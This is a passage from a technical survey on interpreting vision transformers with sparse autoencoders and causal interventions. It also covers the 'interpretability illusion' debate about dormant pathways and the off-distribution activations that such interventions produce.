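SAEs let researchers look for directions without choosing a property in advance. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. People labelled 6,600 features by looking at the images and patches that activated each one most. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. One feature in the supervised ViT responded to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

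Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 features from the base DINOv2 with registers. To find out which ones matter for a task, they trained a linear readout and scored each feature by

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i]\; d_i^{\top}w_c$$

where $w_c$ is the readout's weight vector for class $c$. This is exactly how much the class score would fall on average if the feature disappeared from the readout's input. It measures what a readout trained by the researchers uses, which, as with the depth probe, may differ from what the network's own layers use.

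The top 50 features for segmentation all followed the borders of objects. For classes such as rabbit and fox, the top three included what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. These are active across the image except on the animal, but become inactive when the animal is masked out. In the goldfinch photograph, such a feature would be active on the sky and branch because there is a goldfinch elsewhere in the picture. This may partly explain why Vilas and colleagues could read an object's class from background tokens.

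"Elsewhere" features show why the patches where a feature is active can be a poor guide to what causes it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this in CLIP by starting with a blank image and adding patches of the original until a feature became active again. Adding patches in order of their estimated influence on the feature restored it much faster than adding them in order of how active the feature had been there.

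Fel and colleagues found hundreds of DINOv2 features that were active only on registers, but only one that was active solely on CLS. Judging by the images that activated them, the register features seemed to represent properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. This fits Drexlin and colleagues' finding that registers carry a photograph's average colour, but Fel and colleagues didn't alter the register features to see what would change.

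The evidence for these findings varies a good deal:

| Finding | Evidence | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and lines early, objects late | Top-activating images and patches | None |
| Lighting and blur features on registers | Counts of where features are active, then inspection of images | None for the meaning |
| Border features for segmentation | Weights of a trained readout, then inspection | The readout's score |
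| "Elsewhere" features depend on the object | Masking parts of the image | The feature's activation |
| Separate features for perspective, shadow and texture as depth cues | Blurring and filtering the image | The feature's activation |
| Graffiti supports the class "freight car" | Removing the feature inside the network | The model's class scores |

Changing the image shows what a feature responds to, but only the experiment in the last row shows how the model uses features. Kim and colleagues used gradients to estimate how features in neighbouring layers influence each other and the class score, and kept the most influential ones as a circuit. They tested the circuits by holding all other features at their median values. In the supervised ViT, the circuits preserved 94.1 percent of the class score on average, compared with 30.2 percent for random sets of features. The figures were 85.1 and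 27.5 percent for DINOv2, and 82.3 and 27.0 percent for CLIP. Removing the circuits was a less informative test because removing random features already destroyed 78 to 90 percent of the score.

They then looked at seven ImageNet classes that models are known to associate with misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars. For each class, they found the cue's feature in the circuit for a single image and removed it. They measured how well the class score separated photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 of a method that analyses each class's whole training set.

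This is good evidence that the model used those features, because general damage would be unlikely to improve the separation. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 percent, but if that figure covers all 1,000 classes, it is a poor measure of side effects on seven of them. The main comparison also lacks a control that removes other features of similar strength. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such a control for a convolutional network, and also a reconstruction-only condition, which the register experiments lack.

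Another approach is to change a feature and turn the result back into an image. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does this for DINOv3 features on photographs of birds and cars. Amplifying one feature, for example, makes a strip in the image more prominent. The images help show what a feature means, but they depend on how a separate decoder renders the change, and the model itself may use the feature differently.

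Even changing a single feature may affect more than one property. Fel and colleagues found that many decoder directions in DINOv2 are more similar to each other than random directions would be, and that some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, are nearly opposite. Increasing the white-shirt feature is therefore almost the same as decreasing the black-shirt feature.

Some of the clearest effects on output come from LLaVA-Next, a language model that receives image tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) took the difference between two classes' average activations and added it to all the image tokens. Across 50 random pairs of classes, this moved the model's descriptions towards the new class. For example, when steered towards "pizza", the model described a farm with hay bales as a picnic. Directions derived from the class names worked no better than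 random ones, so a direction with the right meaning in text need not control how the model interprets an image.

### When a swap works through a dormant pathway

A swap can change the answer exactly as predicted even though the model never normally uses the swapped direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

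$$(h_1,h_2,h_3) = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also tracks the input, but it is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is dormant, because it is zero for every input. Now take a target with $x = 1$ and a source with $x = 5$, and swap along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units:

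| | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Target after swapping $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Target after swapping along $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The coordinates along $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so the swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to the target. The swap reads the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and writes it into $h_2$, which then changes the output. Judged by the output alone, this swap looks as successful as swapping the unit that actually carries the signal.

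The hidden layer of an MLP can contain many such directions. In both GPT-2 small and ViT-B, the MLP's second linear layer maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on the task with John and Mary to find a direction that represents which name comes first. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

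| Location | Whole activation | Found direction | Only the part later weights can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer in layer 8 | −8 | 46.7 | 13.5 |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6 | 140.7 | 127.5 |

Swapping the MLP activation along one direction had a large effect, even though swapping the entire activation had almost none. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider swaps there less prone to the problem.

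### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network actually represents information. They argue that activations usually vary along some directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction isn't suspect just because it includes some of this variation.

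They also argue that the test would reject the real mechanism in the tiny network. The direction of $h_3$ is $(0,0,1)$, and the part of it that affects the output is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Swapping along that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length, but the swap formula requires a length of 1. After the vector is rescaled, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. But $v$ passes too, because in a network with a single output, the part of any direction that affects the output always points the same way. We therefore can't use the tiny network to tell whether the test separates real mechanisms from dormant ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

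Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half when the probability of the correct name goes from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so a component that can halve the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

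Wu and colleagues also object to a separate experiment on factual recall, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, because such a direction may only copy the source's answer. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

The two sides agree on what the swaps do and disagree mainly about what this is evidence for. A successful swap shows that a direction can control the answer, but it takes further evidence, such as a matching effect from the whole component, to show that the model normally uses that direction. These objections apply less to the colour and shape swaps described earlier, because those swaps altered tokens in the residual stream and worked on new images.

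### Activations that no real image produces

Interventions can push a network outside its normal range, for example by activating a dormant pathway. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the vertical coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Only a box aligned with the swapped axes would contain every such combination. In language models, the researchers measured shifts away from natural activations after adding differences between average activations, inserting SAE reconstructions and swapping learned subspaces.

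Vision transformers probably have the same problem. In the last layer of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between real tokens quickly leave the region where real tokens lie. Amplifying a feature without limit could therefore move a token towards a concept at first and then away from the tokens the model normally produces.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect the computation under study. If the next weight matrix is $W$ and the change $u$ satisfies $Wu = 0$, then $W(h+u) = Wh$, and all later computation stays the same. Changing a number's magnitude can also be harmless if the network uses only its sign. But whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim, because a change that leaves the final answer intact may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

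Divergences are harmful when they activate hidden pathways, meaning units or circuits that real inputs leave silent in that context. In one constructed example, a network answers A if any of three units is active, and one of these units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

This unit is zero for both examples of class A, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and for both examples of class B, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Adding the class A average minus the class B average to the first B example gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$. This raises the unit's output to 0.5 and changes the answer to A. The intervention therefore produces the predicted answer by activating a unit that is inactive for both real examples of A.

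Another harmful kind appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation still gives the answer A in most contexts, but it produces a third answer when a context value exceeds 0.75. Natural activations produce that third answer only when the value exceeds 1.25. An experiment that tested only low values would miss this difference.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for a subspace. For each swap, they collect natural activations that already have the intended combination of properties, average them into a vector $h_{\text{CL}}$, and penalise the altered activation $\hat h$ for differing from it:

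$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty, applied to the relevant subspaces, cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99 percent. The resulting subspaces also transferred better to classes the search had not covered. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergences from harmless ones.

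Their use of averages could also bring back the problem with mean substitution. In the constructed example, the average of the two class A activations is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,0)$, which activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't classify it as A. Pulling altered activations towards that point could make a valid swap fail.

For photographs, the harder requirement is finding natural examples of the intended combination. To test whether a model uses species separately from colour, a researcher might change a goldfinch's species to warbler but keep its black wings. Computing the penalty would then require activations from photographs of real warblers with black wings. Interventions are most needed to separate properties that always occur together, but there may be no natural examples of the new combination to average.
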